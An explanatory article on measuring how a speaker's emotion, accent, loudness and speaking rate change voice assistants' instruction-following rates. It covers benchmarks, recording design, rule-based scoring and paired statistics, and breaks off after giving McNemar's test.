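# How a user's emotion, accent, loudness and speaking rate affect whether voice assistants follow instructions

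## What is measured when the same instruction is spoken in different ways

A voice assistant takes a spoken request and answers it in text or speech. Researchers call the underlying system a spoken-dialogue model. Users can say the same sentence calmly or angrily, in a common accent or a rare one, loudly or softly, quickly or slowly. These differences in how a request is spoken are called delivery. Tests of delivery measure whether an assistant carries out the same instruction equally well however the user says it.

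A user might say "name three fruits, without using the letter e" calmly, angrily, in a Nigerian accent, in a whisper or at double speed. "Mango, fig, plum" is a good reply in all five cases, because the delivery doesn't change what the user wants. If the assistant gives that reply to the calm version and "apple, pear, grape" to the whispered one, the failure may be due to the whisper or to chance, since language models often vary their replies from one run to the next. Researchers therefore give the assistant many requests in both deliveries and compare its instruction-following rates, meaning the share of replies that satisfy the stated constraints. The rate for calm speech, at normal speed and loudness and in a reference accent, is the neutral baseline. If the assistant satisfies 80 of 100 calm requests and 72 of the same 100 when whispered, the drop is 8 percentage points.

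### How a voice can affect the reply

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a language model (the kind of program behind text chatbots) writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser may then read the reply aloud. Most practical systems use this design, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), partly because developers can replace one component without rebuilding the others.

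In a plain cascade, the language model receives only a transcript of the speech, so delivery can lower instruction following only by changing the transcript. If whispering causes the recogniser to write "letter b" for "letter e", the language model will follow the transcribed instruction perfectly but avoid the wrong letter. If the calm and angry versions of an instruction produce identical transcripts, any difference between the two replies is due to chance. Delivery can also affect the replies if developers add an emotion recogniser that attaches a label such as "angry" to the transcript.

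An end-to-end model processes audio directly, without a written transcript. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, describe the usual chain. An audio encoder converts the sound wave into lists of numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model generates the reply. Some end-to-end models also produce the spoken reply, while others leave that to a separate synthesiser, an arrangement that *FireRedChat* (2025) calls "semi-cascaded". Delivery can cause problems at two points in this chain. The encoder may misrepresent words spoken in an unusual voice, or it may represent the words correctly but the tone may still lead the language model to a different reply.

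Koduru and colleagues tested how much information about speaking style remains as speech passes through a model. Using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered, they trained simple classifiers to predict the style from the internal values of four openly available models. In the later layers of the audio encoders, the classifiers were about 82–85% accurate, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. In two of the models, accuracy just after the projector was still about 78–81%. But when three of the models were prompted to describe the tone in words, their accuracy was only 19.7% to 53.7%. Much of the information about style therefore enters the model but does not appear in its answer. Describing a tone is a different task from following an instruction, however, and a style that a model cannot name could still affect its reply.

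End-to-end models are also less different from cascades than their design suggests. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared the end-to-end model Ultravox with a cascade that used the same language model. On a multiple-choice question about a "mountie" at a subway, both systems misheard the word as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and chose New York City instead of Toronto. Billa then erased the text-related part of the internal numbers in Ultravox and a second end-to-end model, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. The tasks involved classification and question answering rather than instruction following, but the results suggest that misheard words are a danger in both designs. In a cascade, a tester can at least find the error by reading the transcript.

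### What counts as following an instruction

*InSerter* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines instruction following as the ability to carry out a user's directives while meeting every stated constraint. A constraint is a condition on the reply, such as a maximum length, a required format or a forbidden word. Many tests use constraints that a simple program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for text, under the name IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*.

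The constraint in the fruit request is the ban on the letter e. A strict checker applies it to the whole reply, so "Here are three fruits: mango, fig, plum" fails because "Here" contains an e. A user who meant the ban to cover only the names of the fruits would be satisfied with that reply. Test designers have to settle such ambiguities before they compare voices, or they will count disagreements about the rule as failures to obey it.

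Following an instruction is different from answering correctly. If a user asks for three fruits whose names contain no e, "apple, pear, grape" would pass a test of knowledge but breaks the constraint. "Mango, cloud, piano" would pass a program that checks only for the letter, although two of the three are not fruits. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores voice assistants separately on general knowledge, instruction following and safety, and a drop in one score does not establish a drop in another.

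Accurate transcription guarantees even less. The standard measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In the eight-word fruit request, leaving out "the" gives an error rate of 12.5% and does no harm, while writing "with" for "without" gives the same error rate but reverses the instruction.

*Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) found that a model can transcribe speech accurately but follow instructions poorly, or the reverse. The study paired speech recordings with typed instructions, such as transcribing the speech in capital letters only, and scored compliance with the format separately from the quality of the transcript. Qwen-Audio-Chat had a word error rate of 2.49% when it transcribed without an added constraint, but it followed 33% of the constraints in the main test. DiVA had a word error rate of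 44.8% and followed 76%. Because the instructions were typed, these figures don't measure how well either model follows spoken requests, but they do show that word error rate cannot substitute for the instruction-following rate.

Some tests go further and check whether an assistant completes a task. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the best voice agent completed 51% of tasks with studio-quality speech in American accents, while the text model GPT-5 completed 85%. The voice agent's figure fell to 38% with background noise, diverse accents and natural turn-taking. These changes were made together, so these scores don't show how much of the 13-point fall the accents caused. *Talk2Agent* (2026), a test that passes the text from a voice interface to a fixed agent, acknowledges that its final score mixes information lost in the interface with the agent's own limits, failures of the computer environment and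 chance. In its review of existing tests, *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) also distinguishes between sending a correct command to another program and completing the task.

### The four voice variables

**Emotion** has a category, such as anger or sadness, and an intensity. Two tests that report only "negative emotion" may use very different voices. Emotion has no physical unit, so researchers rely on human ratings or on programs that estimate it from sound. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) asked ten people to rate the intensity of frustration from 1 to 5. The synthetic frustrated voice scored on average only 0.73 points higher than the neutral one. When the wording was neutral, all eight end-to-end models tested labelled this mild voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Seven of the eight detected strong anger performed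 by actors in 73–100% of clips. Results for strong acted anger may therefore not apply to ordinary irritation.

An **accent** is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also differs in vocabulary and grammar. A speaker with a Nigerian accent can say the fruit request word for word, and only the sounds will differ from the reference recording. If the speaker rephrases it in Nigerian Pidgin, the words change as well, and a lower score could come from the pronunciation or the wording. Not every test separates accent from dialect. Wang and colleagues, for example, class Indian and Irish English as accents, along with the Cantonese and Sichuan dialects of Chinese. Accent has no natural scale either, so testers can only compare one named group with a chosen reference. A label as broad as "Nigerian" covers speakers of many first languages who sound quite different from one another.

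**Loudness** can be measured in decibels, which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A sound wave of amplitude *A* has a level of 20 × log₁₀(*A*/*A*₀) decibels relative to a reference amplitude *A*₀, so doubling the amplitude adds about 6 decibels. A figure in decibels means little unless the tester states the reference. Digital recordings are often measured in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale), which gives more weight to the frequencies that human hearing is more sensitive to and uses the digital format's maximum level as the reference. Speech normally has a negative value, and a recording at −30 LUFS is 10 decibels quieter than one at −20 LUFS.

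Whispering changes voice quality as well as loudness, because the vocal folds do not vibrate as they do in ordinary speech and the sound loses its normal pitch. A test that uses recorded whispers therefore measures the effect of both changes together. Researchers can test loudness alone by turning down the volume of a calm recording. Shouted recordings also combine several changes, since people who shout raise their pitch and stretch their vowels.

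**Speaking rate** is measured in words per minute or as a multiple of a normal speed. A person who says the eight-word fruit request in three seconds speaks at 160 words per minute, and double speed would be 320. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models agree too readily with users, used 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 times the base speed. Multiples are convenient, but they don't show how fast the speech is unless the base speed is also given. At 1.5 times normal speed, someone who usually speaks at 120 words per minute reaches 180, which is an ordinary pace for many people, while someone who usually speaks at 180 reaches 270.

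These variables seldom change one at a time in real speech. Angry people often talk louder and faster. Even in the controlled recordings of Luo and colleagues, the frustrated version was the shorter one for 234 of 353 requests. So if an assistant follows instructions less often when the speaker is angry, this may be partly because the speech is faster, unless the tester holds the rate constant.

### When the reply should change with the voice

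A format constraint should hold whatever the user's mood, so an assistant asked for three fruits should name three even if the user sounds angry. Other parts of a reply may rightly depend on the voice. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that a user who sounds distressed warrants different words as well as a gentler tone. *ParaBridge* (2026) includes safety cases in which the voice is a child's and the assistant should take that into account before complying with a request.

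Some tests give higher scores to replies that change with the speaker's voice. *SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,303 utterances that vary in emotion, accent, age or background sound. When an angry speaker says "Kids are talking by the door," the model reply sympathises with the frustration and offers to quieten the children. When a British speaker complains about the weather, it suggests "a cuppa", though it is debatable whether users want an assistant to adopt the idiom of their accent. Language models scored each reply from 1 to 10, partly on whether it took account of the voice.

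With GPT-4o as the judge, a cascade that received only the words scored 4.47 on the emotional utterances, and an end-to-end model scored 5.30. Adding a label from an emotion recogniser raised the cascade's score to 6.13, above that of the end-to-end model, which had no such label. A language model given the true transcript and the true emotion label scored 6.74. Ao and colleagues trained all of these systems on replies suited to the speaker, so the scores mainly reflect how much information about the voice each one received.

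An assistant that ignores tone entirely would do badly on SD-Eval, even though it could score perfectly on a test of format constraints. SD-Eval's emotion scores also can't be used to calculate a drop from neutral to emotional speech, because Ao and colleagues left out neutral speech, reasoning that replies to it depend mainly on content. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a neutral version of most of its scripts, but it also supplies a different suitable reply for each vocal style, so a change in the reply is often the desired result.

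A single request can require an assistant both to respond to the user's emotion and to follow a rule. If a sad user asks it to name three fruits without using the letter e, "Sorry you sound sad. Mango, fig, plum" offers some comfort and follows the rule. "I hear that you are upset. Mango, fig, plum" is equally kind but uses e three times. A fair test of instruction following would accept the first reply, although it differs from the one for a calm user, and reject the second. It should compare whether replies meet the constraint, not whether their wording is identical.

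An assistant may give the same reply whether or not the speaker sounds frustrated, either because it registers the frustration and still helps equally well or because it never detects the frustration. Luo and colleagues argue that only the first counts as robustness. The user gets the same outcome in both cases, and the measured drop in performance is zero, but the distinction matters for prediction because a later version that does detect frustration might respond to it badly.

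*Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) measures the assistant's own voice, though it can be mistaken for a study of users' voices because it uses the same four variables and the phrase "instruction-following rate". The researchers told each model to speak in a certain way, for example sadly, loudly or fast, and checked whether it kept doing so over four turns of conversation. GPT-4o mini's rate for sadness was on average 65.3 percentage points lower in the later turns than in the first. The rate fell because the assistant stopped sounding sad, so it isn't evidence of how well the assistant serves sad users.

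## Producing the same request in different voices

To test how delivery affects an assistant's replies, a tester needs two recordings of the same request that differ as little as possible apart from delivery. The tester chooses requests that people could say aloud, writes out symbols as words, settles on one wording for both versions, then produces the recordings and checks them. A mistake at any step can change the measured drop in how well the assistant follows instructions.

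### Writing the script

Most rule-checked instructions began as text for chatbots, and some make little sense in speech, since few people would dictate a web address or a table to a voice assistant. For VoiceBench, later published in the Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Chen and colleagues took their instruction-following requests from IFEval. They kept those with fewer than 50 words and removed any that were hard to convey aloud. The remaining 345 requests average 31 words and 11.5 seconds of speech. They also limited every recording to 30 seconds because some models couldn't process longer audio.

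These requests are still long for speech. The everyday questions in VoiceBench that come from volunteers' recordings average eight words. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that requests adapted from text benchmarks are too formal and long for conversation, so they hired professional writers to draft new ones for *VCB Bench*, a test of voice assistants in Chinese.

Speech synthesisers can misread symbols, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o spell out numbers, dates and characters such as the dollar sign. They then checked the recordings by hand and rewrote the text where necessary. This conversion can make a request harder to satisfy. For example, a written instruction may show the exact brackets that must surround a title. In speech, those brackets become a phrase such as "double angle brackets", and the model may choose different characters from those the checker requires. The request would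 then fail in every delivery, including the calm one, so it could neither create a drop in performance nor reveal one.

### Keeping the wording fixed

Annoyed people often change their words as well as their tone. A user who calmly says "name three fruits, without using the letter e" might say "just give me three fruits, and no e this time" when irritated. If the second request gets worse replies, the cause may be the wording rather than the tone.

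*Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wording can matter. Its dataset, DOWIS, contains spoken and written prompts in 11 languages for nine tasks, including transcription, translation and summarising. Researchers wrote ten English prompts for each task, two in each of five styles: basic, formal, informal, detailed and short. Native speakers translated them, and 19 people recorded them on phones or laptops. One informal transcription prompt is "Hey, can you write out what's being said in this audio?"

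On text summarisation, the end-to-end model Qwen2.5-Omni scored 46.0 with basic prompts and 38.6 with informal ones. On speech summarisation, it scored 45.7 and 40.9 respectively. These scores average the results for typed and spoken prompts, and they measure how closely a summary matches a reference in meaning, not the share of constraints met.

Züfle and colleagues conclude that informal prompts are consistently worse, but their results include exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni made fewer transcription errors with informal prompts (a word error rate of 16.3%) than with basic ones (19.8%). Phi-4 Multimodal, the other model they tested, also summarised texts better with informal prompts. Casual wording can therefore raise or lower a score, and a tester who let angry speakers improvise might attribute that change to anger.

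The simplest remedy is to use the same script for every delivery. Testers who also want to study angry wording can vary it separately. Luo and colleagues, for example, produced a neutral and a frustrated wording, each in a neutral and a frustrated voice.

### Recording people

Hu and colleagues used human recordings throughout VCB Bench because they contain natural variation that synthetic speech tends to lack. An outside team recorded the written requests, and Hu and colleagues rejected poor audio and kept the best samples. Their example recording instructions, for a set of English sentences, require at least 20 native speakers aged 20 to 50, a balance of men and women, and no significant background noise.

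Hu and colleagues tested changes of voice by reusing scripts from the instruction-following part of the benchmark, with the original recordings as the baseline. Where possible, the same speaker recorded the request again in the changed voice. The accent subset has 108 requests in four regional accents: Tianjin, Beijing, Sichuan and Dongbei (north-eastern China).

The volume subset has 100 requests and the speed subset has 46. Hu and colleagues made both by altering existing recordings of human speech by computer, rather than asking people to shout or hurry. Each reply in the speed subset contributes more than 2% of its score, so a few unusual replies can noticeably change the result. GPT-4o rates the replies from 1 to 5 for relevance and accuracy, which is a looser measure of instruction following than a rule-based check.

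Having one person record both versions keeps the speaker constant, but that person may still pause in different places or move closer to the microphone. Acted emotion may also alter pitch, loudness and rate together, and not always in the expected way. In *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), a dataset of shouted and emotional speech, angry speakers talked more slowly than those expressing other high-energy emotions, so a tester can't assume that an angry recording is also a fast one.

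Accent is harder to vary while keeping the same speaker. Many Chinese speakers can switch between standard Mandarin and a regional accent, but few people can speak both American and Nigerian English naturally. Someone who imitates an accent may exaggerate some sounds and miss others. Hiring a native speaker of each accent avoids this problem but changes the speaker too. Testers can reduce the effect of individual voices by recording several people per accent.

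### Synthesising speech

Recording is expensive, so Chen and colleagues synthesised most of VoiceBench, including all the instruction-following requests. They chose Google's text-to-speech service partly because none of the models under test had trained on its output. They also used it to vary speed, volume and pitch, and used another synthesiser, CosyVoice, to imitate speakers of different ages. But they made these changes to open-ended questions from AlpacaEval, not to the instruction-following requests from IFEval, so VoiceBench's results for these variables apply to question answering rather than instruction following.

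The choice of synthesiser can affect scores by itself. Chen and colleagues gave six systems the same AlpacaEval questions in several synthetic voices. The average score ranged from 3.45 out of 5 with CosyVoice's male voice to 3.78 with Google's female voice. The best and worst systems kept their places across voices, and Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent, but LLaMA-Omni came second with both Google voices and fourth with the synthesiser MeloTTS. If a tester took calm speech from one synthesiser and accented speech from another, the scores could differ even if the accent had no effect.

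**Style instructions.** Some synthesisers accept a description of the delivery, such as "irritated and impatient", along with the script. The tester can use the same preset voice for both versions of a request, which is difficult to arrange with human speakers of different accents. However, the words may become less clear. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) measured word error rates for emotional speech of 3.74% for CosyVoice2, 6.50% for MaskGCT and 9.37% for EmoVoice, compared with 1.57% for the original human recordings. A program that estimates audio quality still rated the output of all three synthesisers highly, so a good quality score does not guarantee that a recogniser can transcribe the words.

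Those figures don't show how much of the increase the emotion caused, because the clips were also synthetic. Calm speech from the same synthesiser would be a better baseline. Telling a synthesiser to sound emotional may also have little effect, because only some of the clips in the same study expressed a clear emotion.

A voice-cloning system imitates a speaker from a short reference recording, so testers can produce the same script in many accents without hiring new speakers. *SpokenUS* (2026), which simulates users of task-oriented assistants, uses reference recordings of 542 speakers in four accent groups and adds emotion through style instructions. To express dissatisfaction, it randomly selects a keyword such as "angry" or "disgusted". Random selection makes the simulated users more varied, but in a controlled test it would be harder to tell which emotion had caused a drop in performance.

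A clone can copy the speaker's age and pitch along with the accent, so two clones with different accents may also differ in age and pitch. Noise in the reference recording can also spoil the clone. *Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS* (2026) traced its few failures to a recording that began with a long stretch of background noise. Synthetic accents may also be too mild. Chen and colleagues found that accents reduced scores less in synthetic speech than in real speech, and they suspect that synthesisers move an accent closer to standard English.

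### Real and synthetic speech compared

Chen and colleagues also tested how much synthetic speech changes the scores. CommonEval, one of VoiceBench's question sets, contains 200 questions that volunteers recorded on their own devices. Chen and colleagues synthesised the same questions and had GPT-4o mini score the replies to both versions from 1 to 5.

| System | Real speech | Synthetic speech | Difference |
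|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cascade (Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B) | 4.04 | 4.22 | +0.18 |
| DiVA | 3.54 | 3.64 | +0.10 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.46 | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.43 | 3.46 | +0.03 |
| VITA | 2.15 | 3.21 | +1.06 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.02 | 2.23 | +0.21 |

All six systems scored higher on synthetic speech than on volunteers' recordings, and VITA's gain was about five times the next largest. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the recordings. Noise is a plausible cause, but the recordings also vary in speaker, accent and microphone, so the comparison doesn't isolate it. The comparison also measures question answering, and the effect on instruction following could be larger or smaller.

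Synthetic speech is likely to overstate how well an assistant works for real users. This matters less for the drop in score between two deliveries than for a single score, because subtraction cancels any advantage that is equal in both. But the advantage may not be equal. A model might handle an unfamiliar accent or a noisy microphone but fail when they occur together, and a test that used only clean synthetic speech would miss that failure.

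### Changing loudness and speed by computer

Volume is the easiest property to isolate. A program multiplies every value in the recording by the same number, which leaves the speaker, pitch and timing unchanged. The main danger is clipping, where the program cuts off any part of the wave that exceeds digital audio's maximum level. For example, doubling the amplitude of a recording that peaks at 70% of the maximum would cause clipping, because the peak would reach 140%. Chen and colleagues treat clipping as a form of distortion and test it separately from volume. A tester who overlooks it may attribute a drop in performance to loudness when distortion caused it.

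Shouting raises both the pitch and the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, according to *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020). It also strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones. Turning up a calm recording changes none of these, so the result does not sound like a shout.

A tester can separate the effects of loudness and voice quality by also playing a shouted recording at the volume of normal speech. If the assistant fails on that version but follows an amplified calm recording, the change in voice quality is probably responsible. If it fails only on the amplified recording, the tester should check loudness and clipping.

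Speed is harder to change on its own, because playing a recording at double speed also raises its pitch by an octave. Time-stretching programs avoid this by dividing the audio into short overlapping pieces and fitting them closer together. *Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition*, a study of human listeners, used one such program to compress sentences to 35% of their original length. The compressed speech averaged 269 words per minute, so the original averaged only about 94.

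Time-stretching shortens every sound by roughly the same proportion, but people who speed up do so unevenly. *Don't speak too fast!*, a study of children with a language impairment, explains that hurried speakers shorten their pauses and articulate less precisely. In English, they shorten vowels more than consonants and unstressed syllables more than stressed ones. Neighbouring sounds blend, and some disappear. A hurried speaker might reduce "without" until it resembles "with", whereas a time-stretched recording keeps both syllables.

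Human listeners find naturally fast speech harder to understand than speech sped up by time compression. *Economy of Effort or Maximum Rate of Information?* summarises one experiment in which people responded more slowly to naturally fast Dutch sentences than to time-compressed ones, and another in which they recognised naturally fast speech less accurately. These results may not carry over exactly to voice assistants, but a model also gets less acoustic information when the speaker leaves sounds out. Tests with time-compressed audio therefore probably underestimate how hard it is to understand people in a hurry.

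### Checking the recordings

To check that both versions are intelligible, the tester can run them through a speech recogniser and compare their word error rates. If the synthesiser has dropped the word "without" from the angry version, the two recordings no longer contain the same request, and a difference between the replies can't be attributed to anger. But a high error rate doesn't always mean that the audio is faulty, because the recogniser may mistranscribe a strong accent that people understand easily. That difficulty may be what the test should measure, in which case discarding every clip with a high error rate would hide the drop in performance.

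Züfle and colleagues checked their prompts with the recogniser Whisper, got an overall word error rate of 12.7%, and concluded that the recordings did not cause the models' difficulty with spoken prompts. For Dutch, however, the rate was 26%, and Whisper's transcripts alone can't show whether the recordings were unclear or Whisper had trouble with clear Dutch. Human listeners could settle this. The tester should keep a clip if listeners can write down the request correctly, and otherwise have the speaker or synthesiser produce it again.

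**Speaker similarity.** Programs can turn each voice into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding, and calculate how similar two embeddings are. In the recordings by Luo and colleagues, the average similarity between versions of the same request was 0.94, compared with 0.14 between different speakers. If the score is low, a drop in instruction following may come from a change of speaker. But a low score doesn't prove that the speaker changed. *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* found that shouting shifts the embedding even when the speaker stays the same.

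If the angry version of a request doesn't sound angry, an assistant that performs just as well on it hasn't been tested on anger. Emotion recognition programs can check whether a voice conveys the intended emotion, but they are unreliable on synthetic speech. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026), a recogniser identified the emotion in about 84% of real recordings but only about 30% of clips that a synthesiser generated from text. Selecting the more expressive clips by hand raised the figure to about 50%. When a recogniser doesn't detect the intended emotion, the voice may lack it or the recogniser may be unable to detect it in synthetic speech.

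People who don't know the intended label can help check whether a synthetic voice conveys it. For *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), five listeners heard emotional clips and matching neutral ones, and judged whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. For accents, they chose from a list that included several wrong answers. The neutral clips matter because listeners may hear frustration in those too. The baseline would then not be neutral, and the measured drop from neutral to emotional speech would probably be too small.

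Testers should measure loudness and speaking rate in the finished audio files, because later processing can undo or distort an intended change. For example, if a program sets every file to the same loudness, the loud and soft versions become equally loud, and a test that finds no drop in instruction following is meaningless. In a test of emotion, the measurements also show whether a difference in speaking rate could explain a drop.

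Züfle and colleagues trimmed silence by removing the start and end of each file where the level stayed below −40 decibels relative to the digital maximum, leaving half a second of padding. This threshold is reasonable for speech at normal volume, but in a very quiet recording it could remove the first or last words, which in the fruit request could include the letter the assistant has to avoid.

When one version of a request fails a check and can't be repaired, the tester has to remove both versions. Removing only the faulty whispered clips would leave their calm counterparts in the test, so the whispered and calm scores would no longer cover the same requests.

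## Scoring the replies and calculating the drop

Once the matched recordings are ready, the tester has to decide which replies followed the instruction and whether the voice caused any drop. Published differences are often only a few percentage points, so the scoring rule and chance can affect the result as much as the voice does.

### Checking replies by rule

VoiceBench and a later test, SpeechInstructBench, score replies with the rules of IFEval, which has 541 written prompts and 25 types of constraint. To create these prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the prompts by hand.

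Strict scoring checks each constraint against the reply exactly as the model wrote it. This can be too harsh. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts it in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the reply: the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it.

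Suppose the fruit request has a second constraint: "Name three fruits, without using the letter e, and finish with the words 'that is all'." The assistant writes "Sure, here you go:" on one line, "Mango, fig, plum" on the next and "That is all" on the last.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
| No letter e | Fail | Pass |
| Closing words | Pass | Pass |
| Instruction-level accuracy (share of constraints met) | 50% | 100% |
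| Prompt-level accuracy (share of requests with every constraint met) | 0% | 100% |

The reply fails strict scoring because its opening line contains the letter e, but it passes loose scoring, in which the program removes that line. VoiceBench and SpeechInstructBench average the strict and loose results, which would give this reply 50% at prompt level and 75% at instruction level.

Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower than constraint-level accuracy because one broken constraint fails the whole prompt. In a 2023 test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints under strict scoring but met every constraint in only 76.9% of prompts.

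Loose scoring can also pass replies that break a rule. A reply that exceeds its word limit may meet it once the program deletes the first line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. In a test of emotion, reporting the two scores separately helps. An assistant might begin with "I'm sorry to hear that" on its own line only when the user sounds angry. Under the ban on the letter e, that line would cause a drop in the strict score but not the loose one, and averaging the two would obscure the difference.

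### Spoken replies and ratings by a language model

About half of IFEval's constraint types are about how written text looks. A listener can't hear capital letters, bullet points, square brackets or the absence of commas. Transcribing the spoken reply doesn't solve this, because the capitals and punctuation come from the speech recogniser. If the transcript has no line breaks, loose scoring also can't separate a greeting from the answer. Keywords, forbidden words, word limits, closing phrases and the language of the reply can be checked in speech.

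Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in VoiceBench by scoring the text replies, partly because some of the systems couldn't produce speech. SpeechInstructBench includes spoken requests for capital letters and for JSON, a data format used by programs, which only a written reply can satisfy. Scores on such requests measure whether a model understood and obeyed a spoken instruction, but capital letters don't help a user who only hears the reply.

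VoiceBench uses a language model to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 5. This judge can assess clarity and relevance, which IFEval's rules don't measure, but a high rating doesn't imply good instruction following. DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio received almost identical ratings on spoken AlpacaEval questions (3.67, 3.70 and 3.74), but their prompt-level accuracies on spoken IFEval requests were 34.9%, 10.2% and 20.7%. The two sets contain different requests, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the contrast. Still, a drop of 0.1 in an average rating can't be converted into a number of disobeyed instructions. Zhou and colleagues also object that a judge's limitations can distort the scores.

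A program can't check some instructions, such as a request to write in the style of Shakespeare. For these, Wang and colleagues split each instruction into yes-or-no questions about the reply and had GPT-4o answer them. Its answers agreed with human evaluators' in more than 92% of a random sample. This method counts satisfied conditions, so a drop is easier to interpret than a change in a 1–5 rating.

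### SpeechInstructBench

Wang and colleagues released SpeechInstructBench in 2025 alongside InSerter, an end-to-end model trained on mixed sequences of speech and text. The benchmark is one of the few that combine rule-checked requests with changes in the user's voice. Its rule-checked part adapts IFEval to spoken English and Chinese. The English requests average 35 words and 12 seconds. Microsoft's Azure speech service synthesised all the voices.

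Each rule-checked request appears in a standard version and several altered ones:

- The accent condition uses 13 English accents, and 8 regional varieties for Chinese.
- The background condition adds noise from a set of 80 sounds, such as markets and subway stations.
- In the disfluency condition, GPT-4o adds hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections to the script, so the words change too.
- The "paralinguistics" condition mixes six emotion settings (happy, sad, terrified, angry, unfriendly and general) with different voices, speaking rates, pitches and energy levels.

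The paralinguistics score can't isolate the effect of anger or speed. If the six emotion settings were equally common, only about one recording in six would be angry, and it might also differ from the standard version in speed, pitch or speaker. The benchmark also has 1,000 open-ended instructions and 500 in which the user changes the request midway, but Wang and colleagues report results for those only with the standard voice.

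The table gives English prompt-level accuracy, averaged over strict and loose scoring. A negative drop means the model scored higher with the changed voices.

| Model | Standard (%) | Accent (%) | Drop (points) | Paralinguistics (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InSerter | 39.75 | 37.34 | 2.41 | 35.79 | 3.96 |
| DiVA | 27.64 | 26.49 | 1.15 | 27.97 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.82 | 18.59 | 1.23 | 20.70 | −0.88 |
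| Megrez | 19.49 | 18.31 | 1.18 | 19.02 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 18.28 | 20.37 | −2.09 | 20.04 | −1.76 |
| BLSP | 14.97 | 13.28 | 1.69 | 13.65 | 1.32 |
| Mini-Omni | 8.14 | 8.37 | −0.23 | 8.14 | 0.00 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 7.04 | 7.80 | −0.76 | 6.16 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 19.39 | 18.82 | 0.57 | 18.93 | 0.46 |

The mean drop is about half a point in both conditions, although several models scored higher with the changed voices. In the paralinguistics condition, the whole mean drop comes from InSerter. The other seven models scored an average of 0.04 points higher than with the standard voice.

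InSerter's score dropped in English but not in Chinese, where it was 32.71% in the standard condition and 33.99% in the paralinguistics condition. The Chinese requests and voices are different, so InSerter may still have a real weakness in English, but the Chinese result is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Accents had a larger effect in Chinese, where the five models tested lost 3.4 points on average.

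These 2025 results are for older and fairly small models. The best of them, InSerter, satisfied every constraint in only 40% of the standard English requests. GPT-4o's audio model had already reached 75% on VoiceBench's spoken IFEval requests in 2024, so the drops in the table may not apply to current assistants.

### Formulas for the drop

In a paired design, each request has one of four outcomes: the assistant passes in both voices, fails in both, passes only in the neutral voice (a lost item) or passes only in the changed voice (a gained item). With *N* requests, *L* lost and *G* gained:

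Absolute drop = neutral score − changed score = (*L* − *G*) / *N*

Relative drop = absolute drop / neutral score

InSerter's absolute drop in the paralinguistics condition is 39.75 − 35.79 = 3.96 percentage points. Its relative drop is 3.96 / 39.75, or about 10% of its original successes. Relative drops can mislead when the baseline is low. Mini-Omni2's relative drop is 12.5%, larger than InSerter's, but its absolute drop is only 0.88 points.

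The reliability of these figures depends on the number of requests, but the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that they selected 432 English requests, but the dataset contains 7,718 English recordings. Each request has 17 versions (one standard, 13 accented, and one each for noise, paralinguistics and disfluency), which implies 454 requests. InSerter's score of 35.79% also fits 454 requests. Each request gets one strict and one loose check, and 325 passes in 908 checks gives 35.79%. No whole number of passes in 864 checks, the total for 432 requests, gives that percentage. Out of 454 requests, InSerter's drop is equivalent to a net loss of 18.

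A net loss of 18 could mean 18 lost and none gained, or 100 lost and 82 gained. The second case is much weaker evidence that the voice matters, because so many results changed in both directions. The standard error measures this uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it from the differences between paired scores. Each request gets +1 if lost, −1 if gained and 0 if unchanged, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √*N*. For pass-or-fail scores, this is approximately:

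Standard error = √{[(*L* + *G*)/*N* − ((*L* − *G*)/*N*)²] / *N*}

The 95% confidence interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no drop.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If delivery makes no difference, each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is:

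χ² = (*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*)

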